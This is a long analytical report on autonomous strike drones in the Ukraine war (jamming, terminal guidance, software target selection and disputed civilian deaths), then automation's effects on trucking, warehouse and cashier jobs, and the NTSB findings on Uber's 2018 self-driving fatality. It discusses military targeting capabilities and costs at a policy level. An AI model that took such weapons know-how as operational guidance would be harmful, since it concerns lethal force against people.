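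Faster targeting can cancel out the benefit of a lower error rate. If software cuts the error rate from 1% to 0.5%, but lets a force strike 1,000 targets a day instead of 200, wrong strikes rise from two a day to five. A lower error rate reduces total civilian harm only if the number of strikes doesn't grow faster than the error rate falls, or if the remaining errors are less deadly. No armed force has published the figures needed to tell whether this has happened: how many targets its software proposed, how many its reviewers rejected, and how many of the approved strikes hit the wrong place.

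## Strike drones that finish or choose the attack themselves

Pilots of small strike drones in Ukraine often lose contact with the aircraft before it reaches its target, because both armies jam the radio signals that carry the camera picture to the pilot and commands back to the drone. A person can approve an attack only before the link breaks, and after that the drone misses unless software completes the attack.

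### Where the radio link breaks

Software can take over three functions from the pilot. The first is navigation when jamming blocks satellite positioning, for example by comparing the ground below with stored images. The second is terminal guidance, which steers the drone towards an object that a person has picked on the screen and follows it if it moves. The third is target selection, in which the software searches the scene for objects of a certain type and attacks one. Only target selection makes the drone an autonomous weapon, although all three functions can run on the same small computer.

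The function an army needs depends partly on where the enemy puts its jammers. If a jammer is beside the target, the pilot has usually seen the target before the picture disappears, so terminal guidance is enough. If the jammers are along the front line, the link may fail before the pilot has found a target. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (Stepanenko, 2025), a report for the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), an American research group, reports that the head of a Ukrainian drone manufacturer described this second situation in 2024. In that situation, the army must give up the attack, find a link that the enemy can't jam, or let the software choose the target.

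Many units avoid jamming by flying drones that trail a fibre-optic cable. Vivdych (2026) reports in *20% to 70%* that these now make up 70% of the drones that Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. The cable limits the drone's range and can snag, but the pilot can see through the camera and steer until impact. Russia also uses mesh networks, in which drones relay signals to one another, for long-range strikes on Kyiv, according to Moroziuk (2026) in *'Very difficult to defeat'*. Jamming therefore makes human control harder and more expensive, but it doesn't always force an army to give up that control.

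With terminal guidance, nobody can cancel the attack once the link is lost. A drone travelling at 100 km/h that locks on from 300 metres flies alone for about 11 seconds. From 2 kilometres, it flies alone for 72 seconds, long enough for a civilian car to pull up beside the target. A longer lock-on range helps the drone get through jamming, but it also lengthens the time in which nobody can intervene.

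### From 6.7 drones per hit to 1.3

Autonomous navigation, including the final approach to the target, raises the share of successful strikes from around 10–20% to around 70–80%, according to *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank.

If each drone hits with probability p, independently of the others, an army needs an average of 1/p drones per hit, or 6.7 drones at 15% and 1.3 at 75%. How much money a higher hit rate saves depends on the price of the guidance module. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* gives a starting price of $249 for a small commercial computer that investigators have found in Russian drones. A complete module may cost more. The table uses $500 for a drone and $300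 for the module.

| Hit rate | Drones per hit | Cost per hit |
|---|---|---|
| 10%, no module | 10 | $5,000 |
| 15%, no module | 6.7 | $3,300 |
| 20%, no module | 5 | $2,500 |
| 70%, with module | 1.4 | $1,140 |
| 75%, with module | 1.3 | $1,070 |
| 80%, with module | 1.25 | $1,000 |

At these prices, the module pays for itself if it raises the hit rate from 15% to more than 24%, so it would still save money even if the CSIS figures were far too optimistic.

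These figures may well be optimistic. The paper draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers, some of whom sell these systems. Its author, Kateryna Bondar, used to advise the Ukrainian government, according to Nover's *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*. Interviews can't separate the effect of the software from that of better pilots, easier targets or weaker jamming. The figures are also slightly inconsistent. CSIS describes a three- to fourfold improvement, but going from 15% to 75% is a fivefold increase. It also says that one or two drones can now do the work of eight or nine, which implies an original hit rate of 11–13%.

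The figures also depend on what counts as a success. CSIS says precision is not very high and that Ukrainian forces expect a strike within a "reasonable radius" rather than on an exact point. This accuracy may be good enough against a trench in an empty field, but not against a vehicle parked outside a clinic.

A hit rate also does not measure whether the target was lawful or correctly identified. Suppose pilots launch 100 drones and 10% of the targets they choose are actually civilian vehicles. At a hit rate of 15%, the drones hit 1.5 civilian vehicles on average. At 75%, they hit 7.5. The share of wrong hits is the same in both cases, but the number rises because the guidance makes drones more likely to hit wrongly chosen targets as well as correct ones.

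### What the sceptics saw in 2025

In June 2025 Stepanenko concluded that neither side was using AI drones at scale. A Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested drones with machine vision for almost two years said the technology was still "raw". It normally worked on fixed-wing drones that fly longer distances, but small quadcopters struggled to get within range of their targets and to follow moving ones. Their cameras could not recognise a target at 500 metres.

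CSIS gives an average recognition range of 1 kilometre in combat, twice the distance at which this manufacturer's cameras failed. The two sources may describe different aircraft, since a larger drone can carry a better camera. Both sources agree that fully autonomous warfare had not arrived. CSIS reports that Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year.

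Stepanenko also describes footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet drone locked onto an armoured vehicle, then swerved at the last moment into a pile of debris. This kind of failure matters for human control as well as for accuracy, because the software replaced the target a person had chosen. If the drone had hit a family car instead of debris, it would have killed people whom nobody had decided to attack.

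Use has spread since then. By January 2026 drones on both sides sometimes completed the last seconds of an attack on their own, according to Newser's *Ukraine's AI-Driven Drones* (2026), which summarises New York Times reporting. In August Meduza's *NYT* (2026) described machine vision as in use at scale for the final stage, after an operator has chosen the target. Stepanenko's judgment is therefore out of date for terminal guidance. The spread of terminal guidance suggests that commanders think it is worth the money, but it doesn't confirm a hit rate of 70–80%, since a much smaller improvement would also justify the cost. For target selection, the public evidence is still mostly tests and a few disputed attacks.

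### Ten quadcopters near Chasiv Yar

One of these tests became public on 10 June 2026, when Matthew Sparkes reported in New Scientist on an event organised by the Ukrainian embassy. Oleksandr Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, told him about the test, which took place about two years earlier near Chasiv Yar, a town west of Bakhmut.

According to Glavcom's *Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні*, a Ukrainian account of the article, ten quadcopters flew 3 to 5 kilometres in about ten minutes, then switched to a "Terminator" mode in which they were to attack whatever their software recognised in a set area. The operators had no video and could not intervene. Piloted drones later found one destroyed truck and several dead soldiers there. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) reports two dead.

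Only the aftermath of the attack was observed. According to Lrytas' *Lūžio taškas karyboje* (2026), a Lithuanian account, Kokhanovskyy supplied the technology but was not present, and there is no footage of the attack. Shells and piloted drones were also killing soldiers in this part of the front, so the later flight could show that the men were dead, but not that the quadcopters had killed them, unless somebody had checked the same place shortly before. It's also unclear how many of the ten drones hit anything, and whether the software aimed at the soldiers or the truck.

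Kokhanovskyy also has a commercial interest, since he is developing a battery of interceptor drones and wants Ukraine to loosen its rules on autonomy. But he described the test as a one-off that Ukraine never put into regular use, and someone promoting the technology would have reason to claim more. Ukraine's defence ministry did not answer New Scientist's questions. The test probably took place, but his second-hand account is the only source for the claim that software chose and killed these soldiers.

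The evidence for an earlier case was even weaker. A 2021 United Nations report suggested that a Turkish Kargu-2 drone might have attacked autonomously in Libya, but nobody confirmed any deaths.

### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

More physical evidence exists for a Russian attack on 6 July 2026. A Molniya, a small drone that looks like a model aeroplane, was flying towards a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. It failed to clear an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men aged 41 and 48.

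In *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, a New York Times article reprinted in The San Juan Daily Star, Kramer (2026) reports that Ukrainian officers and forensic investigators believe people programmed the drone to fly to a petrol station and left it to pick the exact target, most likely propane tanks. Bondar told The New York Times that the three deaths would be the first documented civilian deaths from a Russian drone with such an AI system.

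The investigators had evidence that no pilot could have been steering the drone by radio. The drone flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals, and Molniya wreckage from the city had cameras but no antennas. A drone on a preset route would also be silent. El País Uruguay's *Un dron ruso completamente guiado por IA mató a tres civiles ucranianos*, a longer version of Kramer's report, concedes this but argues that such a drone wouldn't need the Nvidia computer that investigators found. However, the computer also held terrain images for navigation, so it would have been useful even if the software never selected a target.

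The strongest evidence is the code on the drone's computer. Ukrainian officials say the computer was not encrypted and that the code listed the types of object the drone had been trained to attack, including propane tanks, but no independent expert has publicly described the code. Reporters photographed the computers in two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed only which model they were. Meduza notes that the newspaper's report does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people.

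Even if the officials are right about the code, target selection may not have caused these deaths. The drone hit a building on the way to its target, so the immediate failure was in its flight. A pilot watching live video might have avoided the building or steered away from the people below. If the drone had flown perfectly, it would have attacked a civilian petrol station, because people had chosen that target.

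Russia had probably been testing target selection for some time. Stepanenko described groups of two to six Russian drones in May 2025 that reportedly selected targets without an operator's approval, with 30 to 50 launches a day. Ukrainian air-defence experts say that tests with the Molniya began in May 2026. The city has responded with about 240 miles of netting and plastic sheets at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse the recognition software. CSIS reports that such software can identify targets despite decoys and camouflage that fool the human eye, but that developers must keep retraining it as the enemy adapts.

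### Choosing the area, the time and the type of target

When software selects the target, people still decide where and when it may search and what it may search for. In the Chasiv Yar test, they reportedly chose a strip of the front and set almost no limit on the type of target. In Zaporizhzhia, they apparently limited the search to one petrol station and one or more types of object.

Where a drone is sent to attack can matter more than the quality of its software. Suppose a drone recognises trucks perfectly but can't tell military trucks from civilian ones. If 95% of the trucks in a strip of the front are military, one hit in 20 will be on a civilian truck. That rises to one in two on a road behind the front where half the trucks are civilian. Only the person who chose the area could have prevented the additional civilian hits.

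Time limits matter because the scene keeps changing after a person last looks at it. During the ten-minute flight near Chasiv Yar, a person on foot could have walked about 800 metres and a car at 40 km/h could have driven almost 7 kilometres. Civilians may have entered an area that was clear of them at launch by the time the drones arrive. If the drones then search for ten minutes, the information is twenty minutes old by the end.

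Reviewing an attack afterwards can only help correct the next one. Gerald Mako, who researches military AI, warns in *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) that drones without a data link may leave no video or operator logs. Near Chasiv Yar, reviewers had to send other drones to find out what happened. Russian forces often fly reconnaissance drones that can record their attacks, so they may know more about Zaporizhzhia than they have said.

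Encryption makes outside review even harder. Ukrainian investigators could read the Russian code because it wasn't encrypted. CSIS reports that Ukraine encrypts its own drone software so that Russia can't copy it. As a result, if a Ukrainian drone attacked the wrong target, outsiders would need Ukraine's cooperation to learn what the software was set to detect.

### What Kyiv and Moscow allow

Ukraine's defence ministry forbids full autonomy in the final stage of an attack, according to Glavcom. A person must identify and confirm the target, but AI can help with the earlier stages. Major Danylo Polozhukhno, whose drone unit did not take part in the Chasiv Yar test, said his unit always keeps an operator in control. But Kokhanovskyy says the government is discussing looser rules with defence companies. CSIS also found that Ukraine has no formal legal definition of an autonomous weapon.

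Ukraine has also kept testing full autonomy. Mykhailo Fedorov, who had recently left office as defence minister, told The New York Times in July 2026 that Ukraine had tried out a fully autonomous system in occupied Crimea in the preceding months. He said it attacked fuel stores and military equipment and killed no civilians. This seems to contradict the ministry's ban. The ban may cover only attacks on people, which is how Tom's Hardware describes it, but that would not fully resolve the contradiction, because attacks on fuel depots and military vehicles can also kill the workers and crews inside.

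Russia's position is less specific. Mako groups it with the United States and China as powers that tend to resist new binding rules because they want to keep their freedom of action. That position is about treaties, not about whether Russian crews may launch drones that pick their own targets, though the wreckage in Zaporizhzhia suggests that at least some crews are allowed to.

Supporters of such drones argue that they are safer than ordinary shells, which fall without any check on what is below. The argument is reasonable if the drone replaces artillery fire into a town and its software can break off an attack. It is much weaker if the drone replaces one steered through a fibre-optic cable by a pilot, who can see a child and turn away. Anthony King, of the University of Exeter, thinks human control is still more effective militarily as well as ethically better.

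### How many drones one operator controls

Ordinary drone strikes often involve more people than drones. The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025) describes a Ukrainian pilot, Lipa, and his navigator, Bober, who flew one quadcopter together against a Russian drone team.

Terminal guidance can help such a crew hit targets much more often without changing this ratio. If the crew launches a drone every 20 minutes, it gets a hit about every 133 minutes at a 15% hit rate and about every 27 minutes at 75%. Crews are also easier to train. CSIS reports that soldiers can learn to operate drones with autonomous features in 30 minutes to a day.

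The highest planned ratio is for air defence. Kokhanovskyy's company, Aero Center, is developing ALITA, a system with 64 interceptor drones and a crew of two, or 32 drones per person, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Українські дрони отримали режим "Термінатор"*. The interceptors would launch automatically when the system detects a threat, but an operator would give the final command to strike. The company says this would cut staff by 70–80%, which implies that the job now takes about 7 to 10 people. These are a manufacturer's plans for interceptors, so they are weak evidence about how many strike drones one person can control.

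The need for approval also limits how many attacks two operators can authorise. If 30 attack drones arrive within two minutes and each approval takes 10 seconds, two operators can approve attacks on only 24 of them. They could save time by approving attacks on unmanned drones almost automatically, since a mistaken hit would not kill a crew. But Aero Center also intends ALITA to shoot down helicopters, and an operator hurrying through 30 approvals could approve an attack on a friendly helicopter.

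## Which jobs change, and how much labour is saved

An estimate of the labour saved has to count the work of supporting the machines as well as supervising them. A crew of two can run 64 interceptor drones, but somebody also has to maintain, load and supply them. Trucks and warehouse arms need similar support.

### How many hours of work a machine-hour needs

If one person supervises N machines, each machine-hour needs 1/N hours of supervision. It also needs s hours of other support, such as maintenance, loading, labelling and inspection. The total is

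1/N + s.

At Waymo's ratio of about 43 cars per remote helper, supervision takes 0.023 hours, or 84 seconds, of labour per machine-hour. If other support takes 12 minutes (s = 0.2), it uses almost nine times as much labour as supervision. Doubling the number of cars per helper would then save another 42 seconds per machine-hour, while halving the other support would save six minutes.

The machine also has to be able to work. Let a be the share of the hours in which it can run. If it does as much in an hour as a person, and people do the work the rest of the time, the share of labour saved is

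a(1 − 1/N − s).

The table starts with *a* = 0.6 because bad weather constrained Aurora's driverless trucks about 40% of the time in 2025. The value of *s* is an assumption.

| Case | N | s | a | Labour saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 43 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 47% |
| Twice as many machines per supervisor | 86 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 47% |
| Half as much other support | 43 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 53% |
| Machine can run 90% of the time | 43 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 70% |

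Better software for rain and fog would therefore save far more labour than a higher supervision ratio. The formula also holds only if the company pays people just for the hours when the machine can't run. A haulier that keeps a driver on full pay for every truck in case it rains saves nothing. Predictable interruptions, such as ice in January, are cheaper to cover than sudden ones.

Amazon's stowing robots still need substantial human labour, even though nobody watches them continuously. Feeding them and dealing with their defects takes about 1.6 people for every 2.8 people they replace, a labour saving of 43%.

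### What happens to the labour saved

Saving 43% of the labour on a task doesn't necessarily reduce employment by 43%. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo explain why in *Automation and New Tasks* (2019). When machines take over tasks, companies need fewer people for them (the displacement effect). But lower costs can also raise sales, which increases demand for the work people still do (the productivity effect). Technology can also create new tasks for people, such as repairing the robots.

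Suppose robots take over 40% of the work in a warehouse with 100 employees. The warehouse then needs 60 people for the same output. If lower costs allow it to ship 25% more, it needs 75, and adding five technicians brings the total to 80. Without any new tasks, output would have to grow by 67% to bring employment back to 100.

Acemoglu and Restrepo worry most about "so-so technologies", which replace workers but barely raise productivity. Acemoglu often gives self-checkout as an example. The shop saves wages, but customers still have to do the scanning, and they don't buy many more groceries. A driverless truck that cuts a 26-hour trip to 15 hours is more likely to increase demand, though not necessarily for drivers.

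The same economists estimated the effect of earlier machines in *Robots and Jobs* (2020). They compared local labour markets in the United States between 1990 and 2007, using the mix of industries in each area to measure its exposure to industrial robots. One more robot per 1,000 workers reduced the share of the population in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%. Nationally, each robot replaced about 3.3 workers.

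Results from other countries only partly match. *Robots at Work* (Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels, 2018), a study of 17 countries, found that robots raised productivity without significantly reducing total employment, although low-skilled workers' share of employment fell. In Germany, Wolfgang Dauth and colleagues (2021) found that robots reduced manufacturing jobs but that new jobs in services offset the loss. Many factory workers stayed with the same employer, while young people found fewer openings in manufacturing.

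Acemoglu and Restrepo also worked with Claire Lelarge on *Competing with Robots* (2020), a study of French manufacturers. Companies that bought robots took on more staff, but their competitors lost business and cut jobs, and employment across the industry fell. So a company can truthfully say it hired more people after automating, even if automation reduced the total number of jobs.

These studies cover factory robots that mostly repeated fixed movements, so their estimates don't apply directly to driverless trucks or cameras in shops. They do show that the same kind of machine can have different effects in different countries.

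### Counts and forecasts

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes counts of current jobs and ten-year projections. Its *Employment Projections* (2026) explains that the bureau generally adjusts the projections for emerging technologies conservatively, for example when there is convincing evidence of a long-term structural change. A forecast of more truck drivers is therefore weak evidence that driverless trucks won't replace them.

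| Occupation | Counted jobs | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Cashiers | 3.50 million in 2006, 3.11 million in 2025 | −6.5% by 2035 |
| Heavy-truck drivers | 2.19 million in 2022, 2.24 million in 2024 | +4% by 2034 |
| Light-truck drivers, who make most deliveries | 1.09 million in 2023, 1.08 million in 2024 | +7% by 2034 |
| Stockers and order fillers | 2.86 million in 2023, 2.80 million in 2025 | +9% by 2035 |
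| Labourers who move freight and stock by hand | 3.00 million in 2023, 2.94 million in 2025 | +2% by 2035 |
| Security guards and gambling surveillance officers | 1.27 million in 2024 | About no change by 2034 |

The counts come from different editions, and the Bureau revises its data and methods, so a change of 1% or 2% may not be real.

### Cashiers and store security

The fall in cashiers' jobs is large enough to be real, but it came later than the Bureau of Labor Statistics expected. An old edition of the Bureau's profile of the occupation, *Cashiers*, gave 3.5 million jobs in 2006 and forecast a 3% decline by 2016. The decline came after 2016, when the Bureau's count was still no lower than in 2006. The current edition gives 3,106,300 jobs in 2025 and a median wage of $15.81 an hour.

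The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects another 200,600 cashier jobs to disappear by 2035, the largest loss in its *Occupations with the largest job declines*. It attributes the decline to both self-checkout and online shopping but doesn't estimate how much each contributes. Cashierless shops can explain very little of the fall so far. If each of the roughly 360 third-party locations with Just Walk Out had replaced five cashiers, the total would be 1,800 jobs, or 0.06% of the occupation.

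Most of the forecast decline could happen without dismissals if retailers left some vacancies unfilled. The decline averages about 20,000 jobs a year, while the Bureau expects 521,300 openings for cashiers each year as people change occupation or leave work. Leaving vacancies unfilled is easier on current cashiers than on people looking for a first job, who can do this work without a formal qualification.

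The figures also leave out changes in the work itself. The Bureau's description of a cashier includes overseeing self-checkout tills, so an employee who moves from serving one customer at a time to watching six machines is still counted as a cashier.

Changes in store security jobs are harder to track. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Security Guards and Gambling Surveillance Officers* reports 1,272,400 jobs in 2024 and forecasts an increase of only 5,100 by 2034, but the category includes many jobs outside shops. Even a large change in shop security jobs might not show up in the total.

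Face recognition probably doesn't save much security labour. In the New Zealand trial, each supermarket had just over two alerts a week. If two employees spent five minutes on each alert, a supermarket would need less than half an hour of staff time a week. But before the trial, nobody was comparing every shopper's face with a list, so the software mostly did work that the supermarkets had not paid anyone to do.

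### Truck drivers and the freight cycle

Heavy-truck drivers held 2,192,300 jobs in 2022, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Heavy and Tractor-trailer Truck Drivers*, and about 2.24 million in 2024. The more recent monthly figures cover the trucking industry rather than the occupation, so they include mechanics and office staff but leave out drivers who work for retailers or manufacturers. The industry employed about 900,000 heavy-truck drivers in 2025, roughly 40% of all heavy-truck drivers.

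Trucking companies had 1,525,400 employees in May 2025, the month Aurora launched its driverless service, according to FreightWaves' *Truck transportation jobs up year over year for first time since 2023*. In October 2026 they had 1,471,300, about 54,000 (3.5%) fewer, according to preliminary figures in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Truck Transportation*.

Driverless trucks can't have caused that fall. By late October 2026 Aurora had built a little over 20 of its new trucks, and each would do the work of only about two long-haul drivers even if it ran 200,000 miles a year. Some of the apparent loss may be a statistical correction, because the Bureau's annual revisions had already removed many jobs from earlier counts. The figures also exclude drivers who own their trucks and work for themselves, so the count doesn't change when one of them goes out of business, and it rises if that driver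 then joins a haulier.

The amount of freight is a more likely cause of changes in employment than driverless trucks. Trucking output fell by 1.2% in 2022 and 4.4% in 2023, and labour input fell by 4.1% in 2023. In 2024 output rose by 0.6% while labour input fell by another 3%, so output per hour improved before any driverless service between Texas cities had started. A comparison of employment before and after Aurora's launch needs to allow for these swings.

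### Delivery vans and warehouse hands

Online shopping reduces the need for cashiers but creates work in warehousing and delivery, because online retailers have to pay for the picking and transport that shoppers in stores do themselves. The Bureau expects retail to lose 27,500 jobs by 2035, while employment in transport and warehousing grows by 3.1%.

Mainly for this reason, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Delivery Truck Drivers and Driver/Sales Workers* forecasts that the number of jobs will grow from 1,531,300 in 2024 to 1,650,000 by 2034. The total includes drivers who also sell goods or deliver takeaway food. The number of light-truck drivers alone fell by about 13,000 between 2023 and 2024, so the expected growth had not yet appeared.

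Drones would have to spread very widely to reverse the forecast. Suppose a van driver delivers 180 packages a day for 250 days a year, or 45,000 packages. Amazon's target of 500 million drone deliveries a year would then equal the work of about 11,000 drivers, around 1% of all light-truck drivers. The real effect would probably be smaller, because taking one small package off a van doesn't save a trip if the van still has to visit the same street.

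Warehouse jobs have also fallen, although the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects them to grow. Its *Occupations with the most job growth* lists about 5.87 million stockers, order fillers and hand labourers in 2023, and its *Hand Laborers and Material Movers* lists about 5.74 million in 2025, a fall of 2%. These occupations include people who fill supermarket shelves, so the fall can't be attributed to warehouse robots without further evidence.

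By 2035, the Bureau expects 9% more stockers and order fillers, because someone has to prepare online orders, but 5% fewer hand packers and 13% fewer people who feed machines. It attributes part of the decline in packers to changes in supermarkets, where many of them bag groceries and self-checkout leaves them less to do.

The forecast for order fillers is the most doubtful of these. It assumes that more orders will require more people, and companies are developing robots specifically to fill more orders without adding people.

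### Amazon's plan to grow without hiring

Karen Weise of The New York Times reported in October 2025 that Amazon's robotics team expected to avoid hiring more than 160,000 people in the United States by 2027, according to internal documents. This would save about 30 cents on each item that Amazon picks, packs and delivers. Executives had told the board that they hoped to keep the American workforce from growing even if the company sold twice as many products by 2033. The newspaper calculated that Amazon would then not need to hire more than 600,000 people it would otherwise have needed.

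Amazon had almost 1.2 million American employees at the time. If sales double while the workforce stays the same, the labour per item sold falls by half. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's terms, growth in sales would offset displacement. Current employees could mostly keep their jobs, but towns that expected new warehouse jobs wouldn't get them.

Weise also described two warehouses. One in Shreveport, Louisiana, used about 1,000 robots and needed a quarter fewer people than it would have without them. The other, at Stone Mountain, near Atlanta, had 4,000 workers. An internal analysis predicted that after a refit it could handle 10% more items with up to 1,200 fewer people, which would cut labour per item by up to 36%.

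Amazon replied that the documents gave an incomplete picture and did not represent its overall hiring strategy. It also said it planned to hire 250,000 people for the coming holiday season and that staff numbers at Stone Mountain could still change. The holiday hiring doesn't contradict the report, because seasonal jobs can rise while permanent ones stay level. But a robotics team's plans are weak evidence of what will happen. Vulcan's wider introduction has slipped to 2027, and Blue Jay lasted about three months.

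### Motorways first

Truck driving is different because software can take over one part of a trip and leave the rest to drivers. In the "transfer-hub" model, a local driver takes a trailer to a hub beside the motorway, a driverless truck pulls it to another hub, and a second local driver delivers it. Motorway driving is easier to automate than driving in city streets and loading yards because motorways have no pedestrians and few junctions.

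Suppose each end of a trip needs an hour of local driving. A 1,000-mile motorway section takes 15.4 hours at 65 mph, so the hub model cuts human driving from 17.4 hours to two, or by 89%. With a 200-mile section, the saving is about 61%. Employment on the longer route would stay the same only if freight grew almost ninefold.

Aniruddh Mohan and Parth Vaishnav (2022) used national shipment data to study this model in *Impact of automation on long haul trucking operator-hours in the United States*. They found that automation could affect up to 94% of long-haul driving hours if the trucks can work everywhere and in all weather, but only 10% if they stay in the southern states where companies were testing them. They concluded that extra local driving was unlikely to make up for the lost hours, contrary to developers' claims.

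These percentages apply only to long-haul driving, which is one part of the occupation. The sociologist Steve Viscelli (2018) estimated in *Driverless?* that about 294,000 long-distance drivers were most at risk. Around 83,000 of them move parcels and mixed loads between terminals, in some of the industry's best-paid jobs. Most of the others work for lower-paying companies that many drivers soon leave.

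High driver turnover may limit dismissals. A 2021 study for the US Department of Transportation, by Robert Waschik and colleagues, found that slow or moderate adoption of automation would require no layoffs, because enough drivers leave each year, but that fast adoption would require some. Even without layoffs, experienced drivers who plan to stay could lose their best routes.

Local work lets drivers sleep at home, which is an improvement on weeks away, but it may not pay as well. In 2025 the median annual pay was $58,640 for heavy-truck drivers and 25% less, $43,950, for delivery drivers. Local heavy-truck drivers may earn more than delivery drivers, but Viscelli warned that the new jobs could resemble hauling containers from ports, where companies often treat drivers as self-employed and pay them by the load.

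### Work that appears somewhere else

Remote helpers are the most visible new occupation, but there aren't many of them. Waymo needs about 294 people, each working 40 hours a week, to keep 70 on duty around the clock. If its 400,000 weekly trips take 20 minutes each, human drivers would need about 133,000 hours a week to make them. That is more than 3,300 full-time jobs, or at least 11 drivers for every helper, before counting the driving between passengers.

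Many of these jobs are also in other countries, such as those of Waymo's helpers in the Philippines and the Just Walk Out reviewers in India. Little public information exists on what these workers earn, so it's hard to say whether companies save money mainly through fewer hours of work or lower wages.

Technicians have to work where the machines are, and they are better paid than other warehouse workers. Weise reported that Amazon's Shreveport warehouse had more than 160 robotics technicians, who earned at least $24.45 an hour, while pay for most of its roughly 2,000 employees started at $19.50. Across all industries, industrial machinery mechanics earned a median of $63,760 in 2024, compared with $37,090 for stockers and order fillers.

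However, there are too few technical jobs to absorb everyone. In its forecast from 2023, the Bureau projected 73,800 additional machinery mechanics by 2033, in an economy with nearly 6 million warehouse workers. Retraining can work well for an individual stocker, but it is not a solution for the occupation as a whole.

### Drone pilots and image analysts

Armed forces also save less labour than the size of a drone's crew suggests. The Los Angeles Times reported in 2011 that the US Air Force needed 168 people to keep one Predator, a large surveillance and strike drone, in the air for 24 hours. They included mechanics and staff who studied its video. The Air Force's target was about ten pilots for each continuous patrol, according to a 2014 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies. If software let one pilot fly four Predators, each patrol would need 7.5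 fewer pilots, which is less than 5% of the 168 people.

Small strike drones need far fewer people, but terminal guidance can increase demand for pilots. If each crew hits more targets, commanders have a stronger reason to form more crews. The number of pilots then falls only if the army runs short of drones or targets, or if one person can control several attacks at once.

Colonel Drew Cukor, who led the Pentagon's Project Maven at its start, said in 2017 that he hoped one image analyst would eventually do two or three times as much work. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University reports in *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024) that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven in exercises, matched the output of the targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq with about 20 people instead of some 2,000.

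That comparison is like for like only if each person now does the work of 100. Signing off on targets, one part of the job, has sped up much less. A targeting officer told Bloomberg in 2024 that he could sign off on 80 targets an hour with Maven and 30 without it, or about 2.7 times as many. If 20 of the original 2,000 people had done this work, the new 20-person cell would still need seven or eight people for it, leaving about a dozen to do the work of the other 1,980.

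That is possible if most of the 2,000 were copying data between systems, searching for images and passing messages, since software can do nearly all of that. But one of the two cells supported a real war day and night, while the other took part in exercises. Networks and digital imagery also improved in the twenty years between them, so Maven can't account for the whole reduction. The figure of 20 also leaves out the engineers who maintain the software, the workers who label its training images and the staff who collect the intelligence.

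The comparison also measures output rather than accuracy. The corps aimed to make 1,000 decisions an hour to accept or reject a target. In a cell of 20 people, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's time. A smaller staff makes it harder to provide the kind of independent check missing before the Minab strike. If vetting a target took one person an hour, vetting 1,000 in a day would take 125 people on eight-hour shifts, about six times as many as the whole cell.

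## Who pays when a commercial system errs

To save labour and run more cars, Uber also cut the crew supervising each of its self-driving test cars from two people to one in autumn 2017. On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of these cars killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona.

### The last six seconds

The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was about 350 feet (107 metres) away and the car was travelling at 44 mph (71 km/h). The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs how the software interpreted the data.

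| Seconds before impact | How the software classified her | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere at first, then along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switched between vehicle and unknown object | Nowhere, or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere at first, then along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Nowhere, so the software planned to steer around her |
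| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

Each time the software changed the label, it discarded her earlier positions, so it had no record that she was moving steadily across the road. It also was not designed to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, and it never classified her as a pedestrian.

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but held off the brakes for one second. Uber had built in this pause because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. It expected the operator to take over during the pause, but the car gave no alert until 0.2 seconds before impact. The software then planned only a gradual slowdown, because it could no longer avoid the crash within its braking limit and Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a crash less severe. A rough calculation suggests that if the brakes had reached that limit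 at the start of the pause, the car would have hit Herzberg at under 20 mph instead of 39.

The car, a Volvo, had its own emergency braking, but this switched off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash, assuming ideal sensors. Its system avoided a collision in 17 of them and cut the speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

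### One person in court

The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was streaming a television show on her phone throughout the drive. She looked down towards the centre console for about a third of the time the car was moving. She looked down again six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force.

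The NTSB named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause. It also listed contributing factors, including Uber's poor assessment of risks, its weak oversight of operators and its failure to deal with their complacency. Uber had no safety division. Its managers rarely checked the video from inside the cars, and investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's before the crash. Uber had caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy in the checks it did carry out over the previous year.

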